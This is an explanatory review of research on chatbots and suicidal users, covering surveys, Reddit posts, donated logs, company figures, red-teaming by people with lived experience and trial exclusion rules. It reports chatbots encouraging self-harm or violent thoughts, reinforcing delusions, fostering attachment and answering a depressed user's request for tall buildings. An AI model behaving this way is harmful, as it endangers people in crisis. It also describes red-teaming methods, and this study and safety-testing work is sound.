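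Varadarajan and colleagues recruited 202 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the past year, all of them had used a chatbot for emotional support and had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed condition. Of the participants, 51.5% had experienced some suicidal ideation and 37.1% had experienced active suicidal thoughts. The team warned participants that the survey covered suicide, gave them a crisis line number, let them leave at any time and collected no identifying details. These precautions are sensible for a single questionnaire, but without identifying details the team could not contact anyone whose answers were alarming.

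About three-quarters of participants found their conversations with the chatbots helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% found them harmful or destabilising that often. Participants with suicidal ideation in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more negative effects. The largest difference was in what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour, where the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. The groups differed on this by 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.86), a medium-sized effect by convention. They differed by 0.47 on reliance, 0.42 on harmful or destabilising experiences and 0.35 on attachment to the chatbot.

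Of the participants with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% had experienced at least one harm-facilitating behaviour, compared with 44.1% of those without such thoughts. So had 19 of the 21 participants who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. People who used chatbots more often did not report more of these behaviours, so heavier use probably does not explain the difference. Chatbots may respond worse to people who write about suicide, or the same reply may do more harm to someone in that state. Depression may also affect what people remember. Varadarajan and colleagues asked all their questions at one time, so they cannot tell these explanations apart. But a company that asked its users only whether the assistant had helped would see almost no difference between those with active suicidal thoughts and those without.

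The survey also provides some evidence on whether referrals work. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis help to 89.1% of participants, but the suggestion had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Participants who had received a suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. That suggestion may be easier to follow, or chatbots may make it more often to people who have already mentioned a supportive friend.

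### What users want after they disclose suicidal thoughts

Escalation means passing a person from the AI system to a human who can assess the danger and respond. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act on it. Three replies continue the conversation, and three offer crisis resources or a human. The favourite reply acknowledged what the user had written and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed most about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

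The researchers then calculated a score for each participant:

preference for resources or a human = average rank of the three conversational replies − average rank of the other three

The score can run from −3 to +3. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means that participants preferred resources or a human. The score averaged +1.30 among participants with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. Preference for escalation was therefore weaker among participants with more acute problems.

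A score of +0.07 means that the people at highest risk had almost no preference about escalation, not that they opposed it. The score covers both a crisis number and a live handover, so we cannot tell which lost support. Participants were also ranking replies to an imagined message, and many were probably not in crisis at the time.

Their reluctance may have practical causes. Of the participants, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared that nobody would look after him if they went into hospital. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because a call could lead to an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that an emergency rescue can be dangerous for minorities who face more police violence.

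These preferences are a good reason to test what happens after an escalation, though they do not settle what an assistant should do, since a person who wants to die may reject whatever would prevent it. If users learn that a certain phrase leads to a phone call with a stranger, they may stop using it, and the assistant will appear to have fewer suicidal users. Evaluators should check whether people keep disclosing suicidal thoughts after an escalation, as well as whether the escalation went to plan.

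### Public posts

For their survey, Varadarajan and colleagues collected 3,342,335 posts from 33 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where people mostly write under pseudonyms. The posts were written between January 2023 and January 2026. Software compared each sentence with sample sentences about AI use and about suicide risk or severe distress, and selected 2,008 posts that resembled both kinds. The researchers read 230 posts closely to develop eight broad categories and 27 narrower ones, which cover why people turned to AI, what it did, how they felt about it afterwards and what they wished it had done.

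Researchers can find things in such posts that they would not have thought to ask about, and some posts come from people who would never join a study. For example, some posters described a chatbot as the last thing they would try before suicide. But counting posts as if they were survey answers would be a mistake. When three researchers labelled the same 100 posts, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.558 for the broad categories and 0.481 for the narrow ones, so the team uses the categories to organise the material. Readers also see only the poster's account of the conversation.

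In the survey, 27.7% of participants had used AI because they did not think their problem was serious enough for professional help, a reason absent from the Reddit categories. People who feel that way may not think the problem is worth posting about either. Researchers also cannot tell whether someone who stops posting has died, recovered or lost interest in Reddit.

Varadarajan and colleagues did not ask the posters for permission. They acknowledge that "public availability does not imply consent to research" and that some people may have been writing only for their peers. The Common Rule rarely requires consent for public posts, so the posters' privacy depends mostly on the researchers. This team recorded no usernames, kept no links, contacted nobody and will not share its collection. It also reworded every example, because someone could search for an exact sentence and find the poster's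 other posts.

The best reply to the objection is that asking for consent could be worse. A person who once posted in a suicide forum would get a message from a stranger, perhaps two years later, and learn that somebody had been collecting such posts. The people doing worst would be among the least likely to answer, so the study would lose those it most needs. This reply justifies looking for patterns across many posts, but not quoting individuals or estimating how suicidal a particular poster is. Researchers can also ask a community's moderators beforehand, which takes little effort and doesn't intrude on anyone.

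### Donated conversations

When users donate their logs, researchers can read what the assistant wrote. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. Users or their relatives shared the logs through an online survey or the Human Line Project, a support group for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. The group had identifying details removed from its logs before the researchers saw them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

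A language model labelled every message for 28 behaviours, such as whether a chatbot claimed to have feelings. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of most human raters 77.9% of the time. For the most sensitive labels, two researchers checked every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. These counts exclude any messages the model missed.

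After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time. In 9.9% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one passage and a third of cases in another. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are deeply involved with a chatbot may both talk longer and become more affectionate.

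The study cannot show how common such harm is, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered it. They had no comparison group of people who chatted just as much without becoming deluded, and no diagnoses or records of what happened to the participants' health.

Researchers can also use old logs to test new assistants. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. It compares current chatbots' replies with the original ones and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with these spirals. Such a test doesn't put anyone through the experience again. But the users were responding to the original chatbot, and a more sceptical one might have changed the direction of the conversation much earlier.

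Researchers can use donated chat logs to give a simulated user a real person's history. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) recruited people who regularly talked to a chatbot about their lives and used the histories of 22 of them, each covering at least six months. One language model extracted facts about each person, and another played that person in 60 sessions with an assistant that remembered earlier ones. Halfway through many of the 14,256 simulations, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. After a crisis, the assistant often recommended next steps before the user was ready, and it frequently left out follow-up and planning.

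Unlike most simulated users, these had a history, though human checkers found that about one in six of the extracted facts was not faithful to the log. The crises were still invented, and the donors qualified by discussing everyday life and health with a chatbot, not by being suicidal. The study therefore cannot show how any of them would write in a real crisis.

People who donate logs also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 users of the companion app Character.AI who donated logs with survey participants who did not. Donors tended to have used the app for longer, to disclose more about themselves and to have lower well-being, but the most intensive users were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each participant's chance of donating and corrects the results for it. Such a model cannot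 adjust for people who never answered the survey, including those who had died or stopped using the app.

### Other people's secrets

Donors can consent only for themselves. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* turned to AI in distress over a partner's infidelity. Donating that conversation would have given researchers a record of the affair without the partner's knowledge. Private details are common in chat logs. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found that about 21% disclosed health information. Of those, 8.57% named a hospital or doctor, and 8.13% revealed a stigmatised condition such as mental illness or substance use.

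Removing names helps, but someone who knows the family may still recognise the story. Researchers can protect people further by collecting less data. In the EU, users have a legal right to a copy of their data, and 300 people used that right to donate their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). The exported files can include names, phone numbers and uploaded images, but the researchers required only the conversations and explained the risks. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, donors could review their logs and remove sensitive passages on their own computers before sending anything.

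Few donors could check a log as long as Sophie Rottenberg's, and someone recovering from a suicidal crisis may find it very distressing to reread what they wrote. Instead of asking donors to check their own logs, researchers could have software remove names on the donor's device and let the donor choose which weeks to share. They could also keep only the labels they need and delete the text. With these precautions, the remaining risk to other people seems acceptable. The AI company already has the conversation, and as *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out, the confidentiality rules that bind clinicians do not apply to chatbots.

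The Common Rule protects only living people, so when the writer of a log has died, relatives usually decide whether to share it. They may be the people the writer was hiding things from, as in Rottenberg's case. Relatives can still have good reasons to share the log, because there are few other ways to learn what an assistant wrote to someone in the days before a suicide. Researchers should be especially careful with such a log, since the writer cannot object. They will also see only the conversations that relatives found and were willing to share.

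### What companies publish about their own logs

AI companies have the most complete records of conversations, including those with people who would never join a study and people who later died. Users have accepted the terms of service, but few would think of this as agreeing to research. In October 2025, OpenAI used such records to estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these subjects, its automated grader scored the new version as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous one.

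Outsiders can check very little of this. They can send the assistant test messages and judge its replies, but they cannot see which conversations OpenAI's detector selected or how its standards were applied. OpenAI also did not report how often replies were unsatisfactory before the update, so a 65% reduction could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. With over a million suicidal users a week, that difference could affect many people. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable, so outsiders may not be able to follow the trend either.

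OpenAI reported that clinicians rating replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement. If each clinician had called 80% of replies desirable at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time.

Company analysis can still find faults that surveys would miss. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations. Some of the faults they identified appeared to be imperceptible to users, and survey participants cannot report faults they never noticed. But OpenAI paraphrases the judges' verdicts, so readers cannot decide whether the judges were right. The results also depend on what a company chooses to look for, which is why OpenAI overlooked the scale of users' distress in 2025.

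Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities, and to publish the results of safety studies whatever the outcome. Companies can reasonably object that anonymised conversations may still identify people. Outside researchers could instead write the analysis and run it on the company's computers, taking away only the totals. Even then, the logs would not show whether a suicidal person who stopped writing had died, got better or switched to another assistant. Researchers could find out by matching accounts to death records, but this would be so intrusive that users should have to agree to it in advance.

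### Finding out too late

Anyone who reads these conversations may come across a plan for suicide. The Pulitzer Center describes how Sarah, who read users' messages at OpenAI, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. It seems callous to label a message about suicide and move on, but whether it is wrong depends on how old the message is and whether the reader could have done anything.

Researchers who read old posts can do nothing useful for the people who wrote them. The Reddit posts were up to three years old when Varadarajan and colleagues finished collecting them, and other members of the community had been able to reply at the time. The study did not create the danger or take away anyone's chance of help. This defence would not apply to a team that collected posts from the previous night. Researchers should either set a minimum age for the posts they read or have someone ready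 to respond.

Donors, however, are in contact with the researchers when they upload their logs. The team can ask them about suicidal thoughts that day and have a clinician call those in danger, with contact details stored separately from the logs. But donors then lose their anonymity, and some people will refuse to take part or hide how they feel. The participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who feared telling a professional might never have joined a study whose researchers could telephone them. Both anonymous and identifiable designs are defensible if people know beforehand whether anyone will read what they send, when, and what that person would do.

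An AI company has the weakest excuse for responding too late, because it can reach a user during the conversation. OpenAI has said that it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, while ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a crisis line. Privacy is a good reason not to have staff read every suicidal conversation. But a company that already searches those conversations to produce statistics should explain why it doesn't also use the results to help the people who wrote them.

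## Red-teaming by people with lived experience

Red-teaming can find an assistant's faults before release, whereas surveys and logs can reveal them only after someone has encountered them. But companies have rarely chosen testers for their past experience of the relevant condition. A 2023 incident suggests what such testers could contribute. The National Eating Disorder Association, a US charity, was about to replace its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, according to Fortune (2023). Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon gave her weight-loss tips similar to those she had been given on a diet programme at age 10. She explained in a story carried by WYSU (2023) that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder.

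The charity took Tessa offline within days. Its chief executive told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot and that the charity had not seen such replies before. Maxwell may have been the first to get one, or others may have got them without anyone recognising the problem. She found it with a few ordinary questions, and nobody had asked her to test the chatbot.

### Eliciting a fault and recognising one

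A red-teamer has to get a bad reply out of the system and then recognise that it is bad. Lived experience may help more with one of these tasks than the other. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) had 225 people try to make a Google model break rules, including rules against hate speech and stereotypes about particular races and genders. Members of the targeted group made about half of these attacks and outsiders made the rest. Members succeeded in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

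When judging the replies, people from the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the conversations they read, compared with 41% for outsiders. Group members more often objected to indirect references, while outsiders more often accepted a refusal or disclaimer as a sign of safety. The gap for stereotypes was only three percentage points and may be due to chance.

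Stricter judges are not necessarily more accurate, and this study was about race and gender, so it cannot show how well suicidal people judge replies about suicide. But it is plausible that they and experts would differ in a similar way. An expert may mark a reply as safe because it includes a crisis number, while someone who has received the same number five times in one night may see it as a polite way of ending the conversation.

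Professionals also find subtle faults. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop where a participant playing someone with depression asked a chatbot for the tallest buildings in New York, and it listed them. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people read chatbot replies and found that some which looked appropriate could still do harm. Affected testers should therefore work alongside clinicians, who have seen many patients. A person who has been suicidal has direct experience of only one case, but that experience includes thoughts they may never have told a clinician.

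### Why the work is a strain

The meta-analyses on suicide questions offer little guidance on red-teaming because, unlike people answering a questionnaire, red-teamers are trying to get cruel replies. A tester who has been suicidal may be trying to produce the words that could hurt them most.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming interactional labour. Unlike a content moderator, who reviews and removes harmful posts made by other people, a red-teamer helps to make the harmful material, often while playing a malicious or distressed person, then has to document the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part can be worse than watching, because people may come to see themselves differently after what they have done. They cite evidence that veterans who killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other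 veterans, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence each had seen.

Typing to a chatbot is very different from killing someone, so the comparison can only suggest a mechanism. A virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real. They showed less stress when they could only read the learner's answers. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

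There is little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes. For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI, and interviewed 22. They report that the better someone was at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making a model produce harmful output, though only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming. One interviewee wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have a long-term effect.

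### The Korean study

The best evidence on testers with lived experience comes from South Korea, where people from universities outside Seoul (derogatorily called *jibangdae*) face a stigma that can affect job interviews and even dating. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to get chatbots to express this prejudice.

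The team's recruitment notice warned of offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. All applicants completed a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard, and told them where to find counselling. Each session took place by video call and began with 20 minutes of training. The participant then spent 45 minutes testing a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and were ready to end the session. Afterwards, the participant had a break of at least five minutes with an optional breathing exercise, an interview, and a debriefing that explained discomfort as a natural response. The team offered contact details for free counselling for a week. Participants could stop at any point and keep their full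 pay, and one finished ten minutes early.

Participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 16 as failed and 14 as ambiguous. They also rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. Kim and colleagues report the change as Cohen's d, which is similar to Hedges' g but is calculated here as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

Distress rose, with an effect size (d) of 1.08; researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the changes followed a bell curve, distress would have risen in about 17 of the 20 participants. The effect size does not show how many points distress rose by. Negative emotions increased almost as sharply (d = 1.0). Participants also became more conscious of the stigma (d = 0.71) and thought less well of their own group and its standing (d = 0.47).

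Individual self-esteem showed no statistically significant change, but this is only mildly reassuring with so few participants. A rough calculation from the published test result gives a range from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.7 on the same scale, which would be serious in a suicidal person.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and accepted the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt drained or ashamed, or felt their future might not turn out well. All five had passed the trauma screening. Yet 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many were proud of their skill, welcomed a rare chance to speak openly about discrimination, and hoped to protect others like them. One found the chatbot's replies hurtful but was also proud of having prompted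 them.

People can want to continue with something that is harming them, so the 14 do not offset the five. But an ethics board would still be wrong to think of affected testers only as potential victims, because most of these participants valued the work and a blanket exclusion would have denied them that work.

The study has no control group. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and some of their distress may have come from hard mental work under observation rather than from the subject matter. Kim and colleagues could have separated these causes by having some participants red-team a chatbot on an unrelated subject. No outsiders did the same task, so we also cannot tell whether affected testers found more faults. The team measured distress right after the task, before the breathing exercise, and did not follow participants over the longer term. No participant reported lasting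 distress, but we do not know how quickly their distress faded or whether the safeguards helped.

The biggest difficulty is that these participants faced stigma, but the researchers did not select them for suicidal thoughts. An insult that upsets a graduate for an afternoon could endanger someone who was recently suicidal. An especially worrying finding for such testers is that several participants took the chatbot's prejudice as society's honest opinion, since it had learned from so many people's writing. "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," said one. A tester who gets an assistant to agree that their family would be better off without them might hear it the same way, even though they wrote the prompt to produce that reply.

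### Testers who have been suicidal

There appears to be no published study of red-teaming by people known to have been suicidal. Some people with that history probably already do the work without having been asked about it. Weidinger and colleagues found that 16% of the red-teamers and annotators in their study reported depression, but did not report how the work affected them.

People who have been suicidal have so far contributed mostly as advisers. In January 2026, an advisory board at the University of Massachusetts published a tip sheet by Harris, Goodman and colleagues, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support*. It calls for people with experience of "acute to chronic suicidal despair" to help design AI tools, and for developers to ask whether the safeguards against encouraging suicide have been fully tested. Psychiatric Times (2025) interviewed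 Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts, about how a chatbot could help suicidal users.

Advice of this kind is valuable and much safer than red-teaming. But advisers comment on how an assistant should behave, and may never see how it does behave, for example in its ninth reply to someone who keeps changing the subject. A protocol for affected testers should let them see real replies while exposing them to as little danger as possible.

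### Safeguards from other occupations

Pendse and colleagues look for safeguards in jobs that resemble parts of red-teaming. Actors learn to "de-role", or deliberately return to themselves after a performance, and to talk with colleagues about how the part felt. To de-role, a red-teamer could test under an alias on a separate account and log out at the end. Some war photographers treat distressing images like radiation, where the dose matters, and write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Researchers recommend a varied caseload for therapists, and red-team leaders could likewise rotate testers between subjects.

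In a study of content moderators that Pendse and colleagues describe, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed moderators may be the most likely to use these services, so the finding does not mean that the services failed. Moderators also feared that company counsellors would report them to their employer. Testers should therefore have access to a counsellor who does not answer to the AI company, and a confidentiality agreement should never stop them from describing how the work made them feel.

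The case for these safeguards rests on analogy, since no controlled study has tested them on red-teamers. Some also suit testers with lived experience poorly. De-roling assumes a clear difference between the performer and the part, but Pendse and colleagues mention actors who played depressed patients for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. A tester who has been depressed starts out much closer to the role, so stepping out of it offers less relief if the old thoughts come back. Moderators also protect themselves by becoming less sensitive to what they see, which may be a bad habit to encourage in a tester whose horror of suicide has helped keep them alive.

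### A protocol for affected testers

The following protocol combines these ideas with the safeguards in the Korean study, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It is meant for adults who have been suicidal, though much of it would also suit people who have had an eating disorder or psychosis.

| Part | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Invites people who are stable now, and asks about suicidal thoughts again on the day | Judgement |
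| Transcript review | Has testers judge finished conversations before they do anything else | Some evidence, from race and gender (Weidinger and colleagues) |
| Scenario writing | Has testers describe a user, whom a colleague then plays | Comments from a few red-teamers (Deng and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) |
| Pairs | Has a colleague type the messages and read each reply first | Judgement, with indirect support from content moderators |
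| Time limit | Allows one short session a day | Judgement; longer exposure goes with worse sleep (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Stopping | Lets testers stop without a reason and keep their full pay | An ethical requirement; Kim and colleagues used it but did not test its effect |
| Follow-up | Calls every tester the next day and a week later | Judgement |

People can be stable and still have suicidal thoughts. Some have had passing wishes to be dead for years and manage them well, and a rule against any such thoughts would permanently exclude them. The team could instead require that a person has someone to call and has had no suicide attempt, psychiatric admission or intent to act on suicidal thoughts in the past six months, though the six-month period is a guess. Suicidal thoughts can return within hours, so the team should ask again before each session and get help for anyone in crisis that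 day instead of giving them a task.

Transcript review should come first because affected people seem to contribute most by judging replies. A colleague or an automated red-teaming program can produce the conversations, and someone else can remove any details about methods. The interviews by Cha and colleagues are a good model. Each practitioner saw only two or three invented situations, each with two replies, and explained whether those replies would leave the young person better or worse off. Reading can still cause harm, as content moderators have found, but a reader can skip a page and does not have to think up cruel questions. The team should include good replies as well as bad ones. Kim and colleagues recommend counting safe replies as achievements too, partly because some of their participants found them comforting. Testers can also point out safe replies that fail in practice. One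 Korean participant thought a "safe" answer seemed hypocritical when the chatbot kept repeating it.

Transcript review is limited because testers cannot follow a hunch. Writing scenarios lets them do so to some extent. The tester describes a person, what has happened to them, what they would tell an assistant and what they would leave out. A colleague plays that person in a conversation with the assistant and reports back after every few replies, and the tester decides what the person would write next. Testers who do not want to read the replies can ask for a summary.

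The scenarios should be about someone else. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, watched 11 professional red-teamers invent characters to use in their tests. Those who wrote in the third person were more willing to push towards harmful content, and one who had tried both ways said that "writing 'I' felt too close". One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees found it reassuring to run prompts that somebody else had written. In the proposed protocol, the tester would invent the prompts and the colleague would run them, so neither would do the whole of the distressing task. However, both findings rest on what a few people said, and neither study chose participants for having been suicidal. Writing about someone else could also lead an affected tester to write something darker than they can comfortably live with, so they should be free to withdraw a scenario before anyone runs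 it.

Some testers will still want to talk to the assistant themselves. Those who have managed the earlier tasks without trouble could do so with a partner, who types the messages, sees each reply first and can hold it back. The tester should choose the partner and agree with them on a signal for stopping, because people may hide distress from a colleague whose work depends on the session. The partner is there for company, so a clinician should also be within reach throughout.

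The 45 minutes in the Korean study should not become a standard, since distress rose sharply within that time. Among the 67 people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, those who spent more hours at a stretch with harmful content tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43). This may be partly because people in more demanding jobs sleep badly for other reasons. A first live session of 20 minutes seems cautious enough to let the team learn how a tester reacts. Testers who want more time, as most of the Korean participants did, can have another session after the follow-up call.

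The team has to make that call itself because people whose mood worsens may not contact the researchers, as the phone-survey study by Kivelä and colleagues showed. Offering a counsellor's number, as Kim and colleagues did, is therefore not enough. A call the next day can reveal that a tester had a bad night, and another a week later can reveal that someone who was proud at first kept thinking about a reply. Industry guidance is vaguer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, recommends ways to let testers disengage and resources to support their mental health, but both depend on the tester noticing that something is wrong.

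### Pay and credit

Kim and colleagues paid participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. Cha and colleagues paid practitioners $75 for 50 to 60 minutes, or $75 to $90 an hour. The studies took place under different conditions, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gap illustrates how differently researchers can value professional knowledge and lived experience. A team that asks a psychiatrist and a formerly suicidal person to judge the same transcripts should pay them the same rate.

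The usual objection to generous pay is that it could tempt poor people into work that is bad for them. This is a real danger, but low pay is a bad remedy, because it still attracts those who need the money most and gives them less for the same risk. A better remedy is to pay for the time booked and never for the number of faults found, so that nobody has a reason to keep going after a reply has upset them. Weidinger and colleagues also paid by time, to avoid giving people an incentive to rush.

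An applicant who needs the money may hide recent suicidal thoughts at the screening interview for fear of being turned down. Full pay for stopping early does not solve this problem. The team can reduce the temptation by paying applicants for the interview and, if a clinician agrees, later offering those who do not qualify safer paid work, such as commenting on the wording of the consent form.

Testers should also get credit for what they find. Some will want their names on the published report, while others will not want a future employer to learn that they have been suicidal, so the team should let each tester choose to be named, use a pseudonym or stay anonymous. The team should also tell testers which faults the company fixed. According to Pendse and colleagues, content moderators felt most motivated when they learned that their work had helped someone, but they often never found out.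 A tester who has spent hours showing that an assistant can give cruel replies may find it demoralising to see the same fault in the next version.

### The cost of screening people out

The people most likely to recognise a dangerous reply may be those it would hurt most, so any screening risks excluding them. Kim and colleagues turned seven such people away. If researchers admit only stable testers, they learn how people remember a crisis, but they need to know how a reply reads during one. People who have recovered may have forgotten how it felt, or may judge a blunt reply more kindly because they know that they survived.

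The evidence that screening works is also weak. In the Korean study, five of the 20 people who passed the screening questionnaire still had worrying reactions, and nobody knows whether the seven who failed it would have done worse. The questionnaire measures trauma symptoms rather than suicidal intent, and it would be a mistake to copy it as a test of who is safe.

Red-teaming only has to show that a fault exists, so it does not need a representative sample. A team therefore loses less by excluding people in crisis than it would in a study that estimates how often harm occurs. If ten stable testers find 30 dangerous replies, no one could justify exposing a person in crisis to find another until the developer has repaired those. Researchers can also learn from conversations that people in crisis have already chosen to have with these assistants, through donated logs or an interview once the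 worst has passed. In red-teaming, researchers would be asking them to seek out more harm.

Similar reasoning applies to children. Cha and colleagues interviewed practitioners partly because studies that need a parent's consent tend to miss the young people at highest risk. Adults who were suicidal as teenagers could review transcripts too, though they grew up with different technology and slang. Testers who have had psychosis may start to believe an old delusion again if they get an assistant to confirm it. They should probably work only with transcripts about other people's delusions.

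The strongest case for exclusion covers one task, producing harmful replies during a crisis. It does not justify keeping people with a history of suicidal thoughts out of the whole project. The team should also adjust its exclusion criteria as evidence comes in. If the first 20 testers review transcripts and the follow-up calls find no lasting distress, the team could ask its ethics board to let in people whose last crisis was three months ago instead of six. If several testers are still distressed after a week, the team should stop and change the task before inviting anyone else.

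## Who may join a field trial and what they consent to

A field trial must include people in crisis to measure how an assistant affects them, although a red team can find many faults without them. Yet most trials of mental health software exclude them. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which 60% to 90% of trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety excluded people for suicide risk.

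### Exclusion rules in chatbot trials

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used the chatbot Ash for up to a year. It excluded anyone who answered yes to any of items 3 to 6 of the C-SSRS, which range from thinking about a method to suicidal behaviour. People who wished to be dead, or had thought of suicide only in general terms, could still join. It also excluded people with any psychotic disorder or a severe substance use disorder. Participants had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results leave out anyone who quit in the first days because Ash upset them.

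Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises. Clinicians agreed with every flag and found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. This is encouraging, but the study did not include the people most likely to write a dangerous message. Hull and colleagues, some of whom work for Ash's maker, acknowledge that they cannot generalise the results to people with acute suicidality, psychosis or substance use problems.

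Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, used a much stricter rule. They gave 45 university students a chatbot or a website for 30 days, and excluded anyone who scored above 14 on the PHQ-9 or gave any positive answer to item 9. This meant that a student who had felt on just a few days that they would be better off dead could not take part. Yet the study taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which clinicians developed for people with borderline personality disorder and chronic suicidal behaviour.

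Even very short studies exclude suicidal people. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) screened 1,300 people for a single 30-minute session and found 271 eligible. The screening, which they describe as a "preventive safeguard", excluded people with suicidal thoughts, but it also excluded people with no mental health concerns and people strongly opposed to using AI for such concerns, so the suicide rule explains only some of the exclusions.

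*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 studies excluded people for suicidal ideation. One of them, the trial of the chatbot Therabot, also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. Five is probably an undercount, because many of the 21 studies were early tests that reported little about safety.

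### The case for exclusion

These rules are justified partly because enrolling in a chatbot study could delay treatment for someone who needs a hospital. Hull and colleagues explain that a yes to items 3 to 6 indicated a need for immediate referral or emergency care. A small team that runs its study online also should not recruit suicidal people if it has nobody qualified to telephone a participant at night.

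*Implementing a suicide risk management protocol* (2025) cites both liability and safety as reasons for excluding people at risk. In *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury*, Lloyd-Richardson, Lewis and colleagues (2015) point out that an institution may be liable if a participant reports imminent danger and the answer goes unread in a database for weeks. An ethics board's wish to contain risk may also lead researchers to tighten their entry rules, according to Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues (2026) in *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*. Hudson and colleagues also think exclusion is often right when another treatment would serve the person better.

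These arguments are strongest for a new treatment that people can get only by joining the trial, and weaker for an assistant that is already on their phones. If researchers turn a suicidal person away from a trial of ChatGPT, that person can still use it without anyone checking on them.

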